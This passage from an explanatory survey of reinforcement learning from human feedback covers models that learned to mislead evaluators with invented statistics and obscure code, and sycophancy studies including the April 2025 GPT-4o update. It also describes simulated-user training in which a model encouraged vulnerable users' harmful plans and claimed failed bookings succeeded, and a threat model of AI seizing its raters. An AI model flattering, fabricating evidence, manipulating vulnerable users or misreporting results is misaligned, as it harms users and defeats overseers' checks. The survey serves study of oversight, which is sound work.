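| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Their error rate rose much more than their approval rate did, so they must also have rejected more of the correct answers.

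Across the three rewards, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after the models were trained, so a few gullible people could not have produced these results. The evaluators also didn't try less hard. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the extra errors.

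The evaluators' comments show how the trained models misled them. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant, or defended one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were consistent and used invented statistics or selected quotations. In one case, the model made up economic figures about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

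The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled loops. Its code was hard to read, so evaluators relied on running three to five tests they had written, and some wrong programs passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout was clear enough for evaluators to find the error.

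Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own model it did little better than guessing.

The meaning of these figures depends heavily on the time limits. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. The questions were not beyond human judgement, since groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers. The reading task therefore measures what happens when a proper check takes longer than the evaluator has. This is common. Wen and colleagues note that much of the feedback on language models comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on it.

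The models were small even for 2024, and it isn't obvious which way larger ones would differ. A more capable model can argue better for a wrong answer, but it also gets more answers right and has less to gain from arguing for wrong ones.

The programming model was never trained on human judgements. Its reward was a fair imitation of them, since it agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). Even so, the programming result is partly about a faulty written reward, because the model learned to pass easy tests, and this also convinced people who write easy tests.

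### A challenge to the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found serious faults in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut each passage off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o rated the remaining text insufficient to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the passage at all.

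The reading model therefore could not learn to find the right answer, and the reward model could not have identified it, so training could improve only the argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model came to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both models, replaced the language model with a newer one that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Training on the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the predicted reward rose too. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model barely did better than guessing, although its accuracy no longer fell during training. The missing text therefore explains why the original model could not improve, but it does not by itself explain why accuracy had fallen slightly.

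Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that many companies cannot afford to train on the full texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The second point is reasonable, since the experiment was about evaluators who can't check the source. The first is weaker, because cutting the text that the policy reads does not imitate a hurried evaluator, and it removes the policy's chance of earning reward by being right. The original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its training as standard practice.

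Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget and did not repeat much of the work, including the human evaluations and the training on the task-specific reward that raised false approvals from 41.0% to 65.1%. They expect the same problem in that training because its reward model did not see the passages either. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

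The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that training can teach a model to get past human checks. The reading result shows that people with the passage in front of them approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, but the training was so unusual that the size of the effect is weak evidence about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this experiment shows how often normal training produces models that mislead people, though they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to do so.

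*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports related evidence from a different set-up. RLHF raised the share of a model's responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also made several kinds of misleading language more common. On a set of political questions, weasel words rose by about 10%, empty rhetoric by about 6%, and unverified claims and true but misleading statements by about 4% each. These figures don't show how many readers were misled.

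### What time and money can fix

Better working conditions for evaluators would reduce some of these failures. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) distinguish problems that developers could address by using RLHF better from fundamental problems, which they could overcome only with something that is no longer RLHF.

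They count carelessness, tiredness and lack of time as tractable. Companies often pay evaluators per example, which encourages them to hurry, and some workers have passed their tasks on to chatbots. Developers can change the pay and check the work. They also count partial observation as tractable, and the robot hand example supports this, since a few white lines solved the problem.

Better pay has limits, however. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgements, and the evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs, but their error rates still rose. More time would probably have helped with the reading questions, but a thorough check by five people, at 15 minutes each, would take 75 minutes of work per question instead of three, or 25 times as much. Casper and colleagues treat this trade-off between cost and quality as fundamental because budgets are always finite.

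They also think that people will judge difficult tasks badly even with full information and plenty of time. They cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators had unlimited time to look for errors in a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical ones. In another study they cite, people overlooked security flaws that AI coding assistants had introduced. Paying the same evaluators to look for longer may not help if they don't recognise a flaw when they see it, but giving them AI assistants might.

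The last fundamental problem they list with evaluators' judgement is that people can be misled. Better evaluators are misled less often, but the reward still measures their approval.

The two categories overlap, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator who doesn't have time to read a log of several thousand lines is in much the same position as one who can't see it. Giving evaluators more information can therefore leave them with more than they can read carefully, and if the log is too technical for them, even a careful reading won't be enough.

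### Whether learning the errors is fatal

Yudkowsky has made the much stronger claim that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people who gave them. In a passage that *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes in full, he says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The most accurate prediction of their ratings has to include those errors, so a system that learns to predict the ratings well learns a mistaken account of what people want.

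The argument about learning is sound, and the robot hand is a small example of it. But training doesn't necessarily make every such error worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines people's preference for answers that agree with them, and proves that training increases agreement when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers the starting model could give.

The claim about killing people is harder to establish. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a slightly wrong reward should be catastrophic, since people would lose value only in the places where it was wrong. As an example, he says that at 20 he tried to read as many pages a day as possible and drifted towards lighter books. He got little of what he had wanted from reading, but the result wasn't a disaster.

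The other participant answers that an approximation is safe only if it is roughly right everywhere. Human ratings are very wrong in some situations, and a system that optimises hard will look for those situations. A powerful system might arrange whatever its evaluators' cameras can see and neglect everything else, or force the evaluators to press the approval button. The robot hand fits the first half of this answer, since its evaluators may have judged most clips correctly, but training still led the hand to the position they misjudged.

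The first participant replies that evaluators would give terrible ratings to a system that seized people, so training would teach it not to. The other answers that if the system understands how its training works, it may learn only that seizing simulated people earns a bad rating from the real evaluators outside the simulation. Once it can seize the real evaluators, nobody is left to give the bad rating. But early in training, before it has a detailed picture of where ratings come from, a system might learn a plain aversion to harming people. The first participant thinks some of this aversion could survive.

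The second participant also points out that Yudkowsky's claim describes what would happen if a system optimised hard for human ratings, but leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a system. The robot hand and the programming model both came to exploit their evaluators' errors, but neither showed any sign of pursuing ratings as a goal, and neither had the means to interfere with the people rating it.

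## When the signal is users' approval

When a chatbot's users supply the ratings, the reward measures whether they liked the reply. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers followed written instructions, and most of the requests came from other people. Users who click thumbs up have no instructions and often have a stake in the answer. Someone who asks what is wrong with their novel may sincerely want to know, but may still click thumbs up more often when told that very little is wrong.

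Suppose honest criticism of a user's novel earns a thumbs up 50% of the time and praise earns one 70% of the time. The developer wanted the model to be helpful, but training uses only the ratings, so it makes praise more likely whether or not the novel is good. The rating is the proxy reward, and the benefit to the writer is the true reward. A model that has learned to praise every novel is pursuing the feedback literally. The result is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

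The evaluators who approved broken programs wrongly believed the code worked. The novelist could approve a flattering answer without being mistaken, because people can enjoy flattery even when they recognise it. Users also tend to reveal what would please them. A model rarely has any information about the contractor who will rate its answer, but the prompt can show that the user wrote the novel.

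### What people's choices rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants were more positive about an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

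To see whether human feedback encourages this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or agreed more with the user. The researchers fitted the usual preference formula, writing the difference in reward between answers A and B as a weighted sum, Σ αᵢφᵢ. The value of φᵢ is 1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the weight people gave that feature. No feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most influential. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

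Sharma and colleagues next collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with the user against replies that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the agreeing reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no reasons, so the agreeing replies may have scored higher partly because they were more detailed. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowd-workers usually preferred the explained correction too, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. These rates are for unusually polished flattery, because each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

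Optimizing against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Claude 2 became more likely to flatter users' work and repeat their mistakes during reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two kinds of sycophancy declined. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human feedback can't have been its only source.

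Researchers at Meta have since narrowed the claim. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They had a language model grade how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human preferences. In the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement.

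The collections differed most when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less validating one. The gap in Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones. Its votes come from real users of an open website, so they are the closest of the three to the feedback a product collects. But the collections also contain different questions, so the voters' role may not explain the whole difference. Training can amplify even a small preference for agreement.

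### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

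OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

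A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on users' clicks (the numbers are invented). If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. If that share falls to 60%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favor flattery. OpenAI has not published its weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

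Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test appeared to like it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because of the users' approval.

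The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured whether users liked the model's replies, and training had already pushed the model towards replies that users liked. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the test. The testers were useful because they instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

OpenAI called the release the wrong decision. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback. A post on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

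### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI then trained against sycophancy directly. It scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to a passage from its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary that quotes these figures, welcomes the drop but warns that a model trained against obvious flattery may learn a kind that people don't notice. The fall in real traffic is encouraging, but a lower score is weaker evidence of improvement when the model was trained on a similar score.

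Other researchers have found sycophancy that doesn't involve false facts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one example from the study, in which a person had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up commendable, whereas the top-voted human commenter explained that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. The study included older models such as GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

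Newer models also give in under pressure. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a user who is confidently wrong and brings a new argument at every turn, for up to 25 turns. The table gives the percentage of 100 conversations in which each model ended up asserting the user's false belief or stereotype as a general truth.

| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
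|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

Up to 8 of the failures in each false-belief column came from models that didn't give the right answer in the first place. In many others, the model still had the right answer when it gave in. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, correctly told the user that traffic lights detect cars by their metal, then agreed at turn 12 that they detect cars by weight. In its written reasoning, it called this a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed, so better knowledge alone would not have prevented those failures.

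Few real users argue for 25 turns without conceding anything, so the later columns are closer to stress-test results than to everyday rates. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the conversations, including its own, though a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88 of them. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the behaviour comes from training on human approval.

What a model is told about the user also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different person also raised it, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. Measurements can also depend on how the model is accessed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies to the same 1,000 prompts in companies'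 chat apps and in their programming interfaces. The tests differ too much for the published figures to show a single trend.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what training on user feedback might teach a model besides flattery, which is a mild way to win approval. They started with a small Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down, and training made the approved kinds of reply more likely.

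They used four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rewarded it for supporting them. In another, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and they could not see the error. In a third, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they went ahead and enjoyed it. In the last, users asked questions about politics in wording that revealed their views.

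Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, to leave out the risks of smoking, and to endorse extreme political opinions. In the booking setting, it sometimes tried to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Most people who confide in a therapist don't want encouragement to relapse, so the researchers reran the therapy setting so that harmful replies could win over only 2% of users. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while descriptions of the others implied that they were independent. The trained model gave the 98% appropriate advice and encouraged the 2% in their harmful plans. The model could also learn to treat the two groups differently based on differences other than gullibility.

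Some invented ratings show why such a small share is enough. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.1, while vulnerable users rate good advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9. Good advice for everyone averages

0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790

and encouragement for everyone averages only 0.116. But a model that can tell the two groups apart can average

0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

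The best policy therefore targets the vulnerable users however few there are, although training may not find that policy if there are very few. Average approval rises by only 0.012, so a developer would see a slightly more popular model and no sign of what had changed.

The harmful models also often scored no worse than the original on standard published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training material, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to discourage users from booking, which the judging model was less likely to catch.

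The simulation shows that ordinary training will produce a model that identifies and exploits such users if their clicks supply the reward and something in the conversation distinguishes them from other users. It cannot show how many such users there are, because the researchers chose the 2% figure. They also wrote the instructions that told simulated users how to respond. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting about harmful actions is unrealistic, and they ran no experiments with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. Real training would also combine clicks with other rewards, as OpenAI's did. The GPT-4o episode is evidence that real approval can favour unhealthy replies, but OpenAI did not report that its model targeted particular users.

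### Whose approval counts

Even careful, honest feedback from a user represents only that user's view. Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic one were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. The other person in the conflict was less likely to get an apology and had no way to rate the replies. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect, and neither did making it sound less friendly.

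Users may also approve of a response and later change their minds. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that their flight is booked, and the user gives a thumbs up. If they find out at the airport that there is no booking, the rating has already been counted. Effects on society are even harder to capture through user ratings. If a chatbot endorses everyone's political opinions, each user may be satisfied while public debate gets worse.

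Averaging the ratings doesn't settle such conflicts. Suppose half of all users hold a political view and half oppose it. A balanced answer gets 0.6 from everyone, while an answer that takes a side gets 0.9 from supporters and 0.2 from opponents. If the model has to give everyone the same answer, the balanced one has the higher average, 0.6 compared with 0.55. But each person rates only their own conversation, so a model that can guess their view from the question can agree with everyone and average 0.9. The average then rewards telling people different things, and neither half sees the answers the other half gets.

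Averages also don't reflect how serious each outcome is. If a breezy reply about stopping a medicine pleases 90 people and leads 10 to relapse, the clicks will favour it by at least 90 to 10, because some of the 10 may click their approval before they fall ill.

OpenAI acknowledged that, with users in every culture, "a single default can't capture every preference". Personalisation is an obvious response, and it suits differences of taste, such as the preferred length or formality of a reply. It works less well when the user needs correction, as the 7-point rise with matching profiles suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend asking a more representative group of people and checking that the data contain enough cases where the user is wrong. A more representative group would include people missing from the current sample, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give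 each person's feedback.

### The case against feedback, and a narrower role for it

In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) argue that this decision is political and that RLHF makes it look like engineering. Developers say they train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Anthropic's researchers let crowd-workers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness largely as they saw fit. Those workers need particular skills and equipment to get the job, and they have reason to give the ratings they think a Western employer wants. Companies rarely disclose who these workers are. The resulting values then spread to people who had no part in choosing them.

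Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also argue that the three goals conflict. A friendly, humanlike reply may seem more helpful, but a model that writes "I'm sorry" suggests feelings that, in their view, it doesn't have. Choosing between two harmful answers yields the less harmful one, which may still be unacceptable. They grant that feedback has improved language models in various ways, but they object to treating it as sufficient for safety. They would prefer smaller models with limited purposes, whose requirements the affected people can discuss.

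The argument that ratings can't decide whose values matter is convincing. The claim that training for human preference directly correlates with sycophancy is too strong, given how much the treatment of users who were wrong varied across the three collections of choices. The proposed alternative is to have a group write requirements, but that group must also choose between people's interests, and it will not foresee every use. Feedback can reveal failures that the requirements missed.

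A more modest defence treats approval as one input among several. OpenAI says its rewards also reflect whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. A thumbs down can prompt someone to investigate, because in OpenAI's experience it usually means that something went wrong. Specialists can also judge replies that a user in distress may be unable to judge. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of standards OpenAI had set itself.

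But all these inputs existed in April 2025. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, expert testers had noticed something odd, and the reward combined several signals. OpenAI still released the update because it let favourable clicks outweigh the testers' doubts. Written rules and expert review protect users from sycophancy only if they can stop a release that users like. The rules also need checking, even when AI raters apply them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a small model wrongly agreed about 3 percentage points more often when marking schemes emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played those values down.

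## People and AI assistants evaluating together

People can often confirm an error that they would not have found by themselves. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open files only from a folder called /safedir. The program checks whether a file's path starts with those characters, so it also accepts files from a folder called /safedir2. A reviewer could easily miss this mistake, but needs only a few seconds to confirm it once an AI assistant has pointed it out.

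Joint evaluation tries to use this difference. An assistant can criticise an answer, argue with another assistant in front of a judge, or split a long task into parts that a person can check. It can also rate the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to people. In the most automated form, AI raters do all the judging, and people only write the principles that the raters apply.

### Critiques of summaries and code

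The assistant writes a critique listing possible faults in an answer to a task. The evaluator checks the list, keeps the valid points, adds any others and rates the answer.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this kind of joint evaluation at OpenAI on summaries of stories, Wikipedia articles and news. They trained a language model on critiques that people had written. One summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. Evaluators saw eight of the model's critiques beside each summary and could adopt any of them with a click.

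With this help, evaluators reported about 50% more flaws than those working alone. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for unaided evaluators, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. But people who see eight criticisms might accept bad ones, so the researchers had some writers plant a subtle flaw in a summary and record what it was. Unaided evaluators found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Assisted evaluators found it 45% of the time, which means they still missed more than half of the planted flaws, even with no time limit. The writers judged 73% of the unaided evaluators' criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted evaluators', so most of the additional flaws were real.

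The assisted evaluators reported 50% more criticisms than the unaided evaluators. They adopted about as many from the model as the unaided evaluators wrote in total, so they must have written only about half as many of their own. About two-thirds of their criticisms therefore came from the model. This doesn't prove that they searched less carefully, since they might have found some of the adopted flaws anyway.

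Saunders and colleagues also found that the model could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to identify the flaw. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between detecting flaws and identifying them did not clearly shrink. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) adds that these summaries were not a hard test, because a person could evaluate one in about ten minutes.

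McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, then studied critiques of code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each program, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, using RLHF with these rankings.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT had an advantage, however, because it had trained mostly on inserted bugs. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time, but that set included only mistakes a person had already noticed.

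CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, far more often than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. When contractors started from a critique CriticGPT had written, they mainly filtered its claims, often deleting comments and less often adding any. The resulting critiques were more complete than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they were no more complete but contained fewer invented bugs.

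In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. People who reviewed its critiques agreed in 24% of cases that the problem it flagged seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of a "flawless" answer that much only 6% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the improved ratings. They warn that a critic can remove some human biases but introduce consistent ones of its own, which could make training worse.

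A correct verdict can also hide this kind of failure. An evaluator might reject a faulty program because of an invented bug and miss the real one. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe that most research on joint evaluation records only whether the verdict was right. They assembled faulty solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on many of the errors, so that researchers can also check whether a critique found the real fault.

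### Two assistants on opposite sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question. Each system also attacks the other's answer over several rounds, and a judge then picks a winner. During training, the winner gets the reward. The researchers hope that a false answer is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its weakest point.

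A judge could settle a question that is too large to check directly by having two debaters narrow it down. Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000, but the true total is 49,990. The opponent disputes this, so the first debater has to give a total for each half of the list. If the two totals add up to 50,000, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent picks that half. After ten rounds of halving, only one number is left, and the judge can look it up.

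*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the general result that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only a reasonably short calculation can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take an astronomically long time. The proof assumes that the judge gets the final step right and that the opponent can find the faulty half. An argument about surgery or foreign policy may not have a final step that the judge can look up.

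Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer about half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged questions about stories they had not read, while the debaters and advisers could quote from the text. When the debaters and advisers were also people, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Dishonest human advisers fooled judges in 40% of cases. When AI systems argued instead, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, which is not a significant difference. The AI debaters used fewer than half as many quotations as human debaters, and 35% of the text they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

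The judges in that experiment could not read the story, so they depended on the debaters for evidence. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises debate research for relying on such settings, which produced most of the positive results. The barrier is artificial, because giving the judges the text would remove it. Oversight is harder when a judge has the evidence but can't assess it.

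In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came closer to this problem by recruiting people who knew little about the subject and giving neither side a hidden text. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported early research. Each person chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not change significantly after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

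These figures are encouraging, but weaker evidence than the 16-point rise suggests. With two answers to choose from, random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. If the 507 participants were split roughly evenly across the five human experiments, each experiment had about 100 judges, and guessing could have produced the 57.6%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged the same debate and the researchers took a weighted vote.

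Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In one test, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. This matters for training because AI judges would probably have to decide most debates, as there are too many for people to read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) warns that a weak judge who listens to only one adviser may reward that adviser's mistakes.

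Debate may improve training even if it doesn't improve every verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that training through debate produces less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback. They also cite an experiment in which a similar method improved mathematical accuracy while the debaters learned to exploit the judge. A stronger debater is better at both exposing errors and exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four simple games in which debate worked best at a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

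### Splitting a task into parts

A person who can't judge a whole output may be able to judge pieces of it. An AI assistant divides a long task into smaller questions, people check some or all of the answers, and the assistant combines the answers into a verdict. OpenAI used this approach for book summaries. Checking a summary against the whole book takes many hours, but an evaluator can compare it with chapter summaries much more quickly. The verdict depends on the chapter summaries being accurate.

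In mathematics, the parts can be the steps of a solution. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites evidence that supervising each step can work better than supervising only the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this approach works best when each step has a verifiable answer, which is often not the case in open-ended work by AI agents. An agent that reorganises a company's files may take thousands of steps that are harmless on their own but together delete something the company needed.

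A solution can miss the purpose of a task even when every step is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that solve difficult science problems by bisection, a numerical search that repeatedly halves the range containing the answer. The steps and the answer are correct, but the model has avoided the analysis that the problem was meant to test. A program that looked for faulty steps was a poor detector of these shortcuts, since only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained a shortcut. Someone has to compare the whole solution with the purpose of the task, and this is easier to forget when the solution is divided into steps.

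*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* divides evaluation among specialists, who rule out wrong answers in their own fields. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but can say that it isn't a heart disease. These partial answers can be used to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that is wrong 30% of the time will pick the excluded diagnosis in about 10% of cases, so multiplying that rate by three gives its error rate. If experts mostly rule out obviously wrong diagnoses, which the model also avoids, the estimate will overstate the model's accuracy.

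In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini divide questions into parts and answer each part. People saw all the parts and supplied answers where the model's confidence was below 0.8, and the model then assembled a final answer. On questions where the model had been unsure, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for questions about long passages, 18 for very hard academic questions and 10 for factual questions that require a web search. The set had only 191 questions from eight sources, so each gain comes from a small number of questions.

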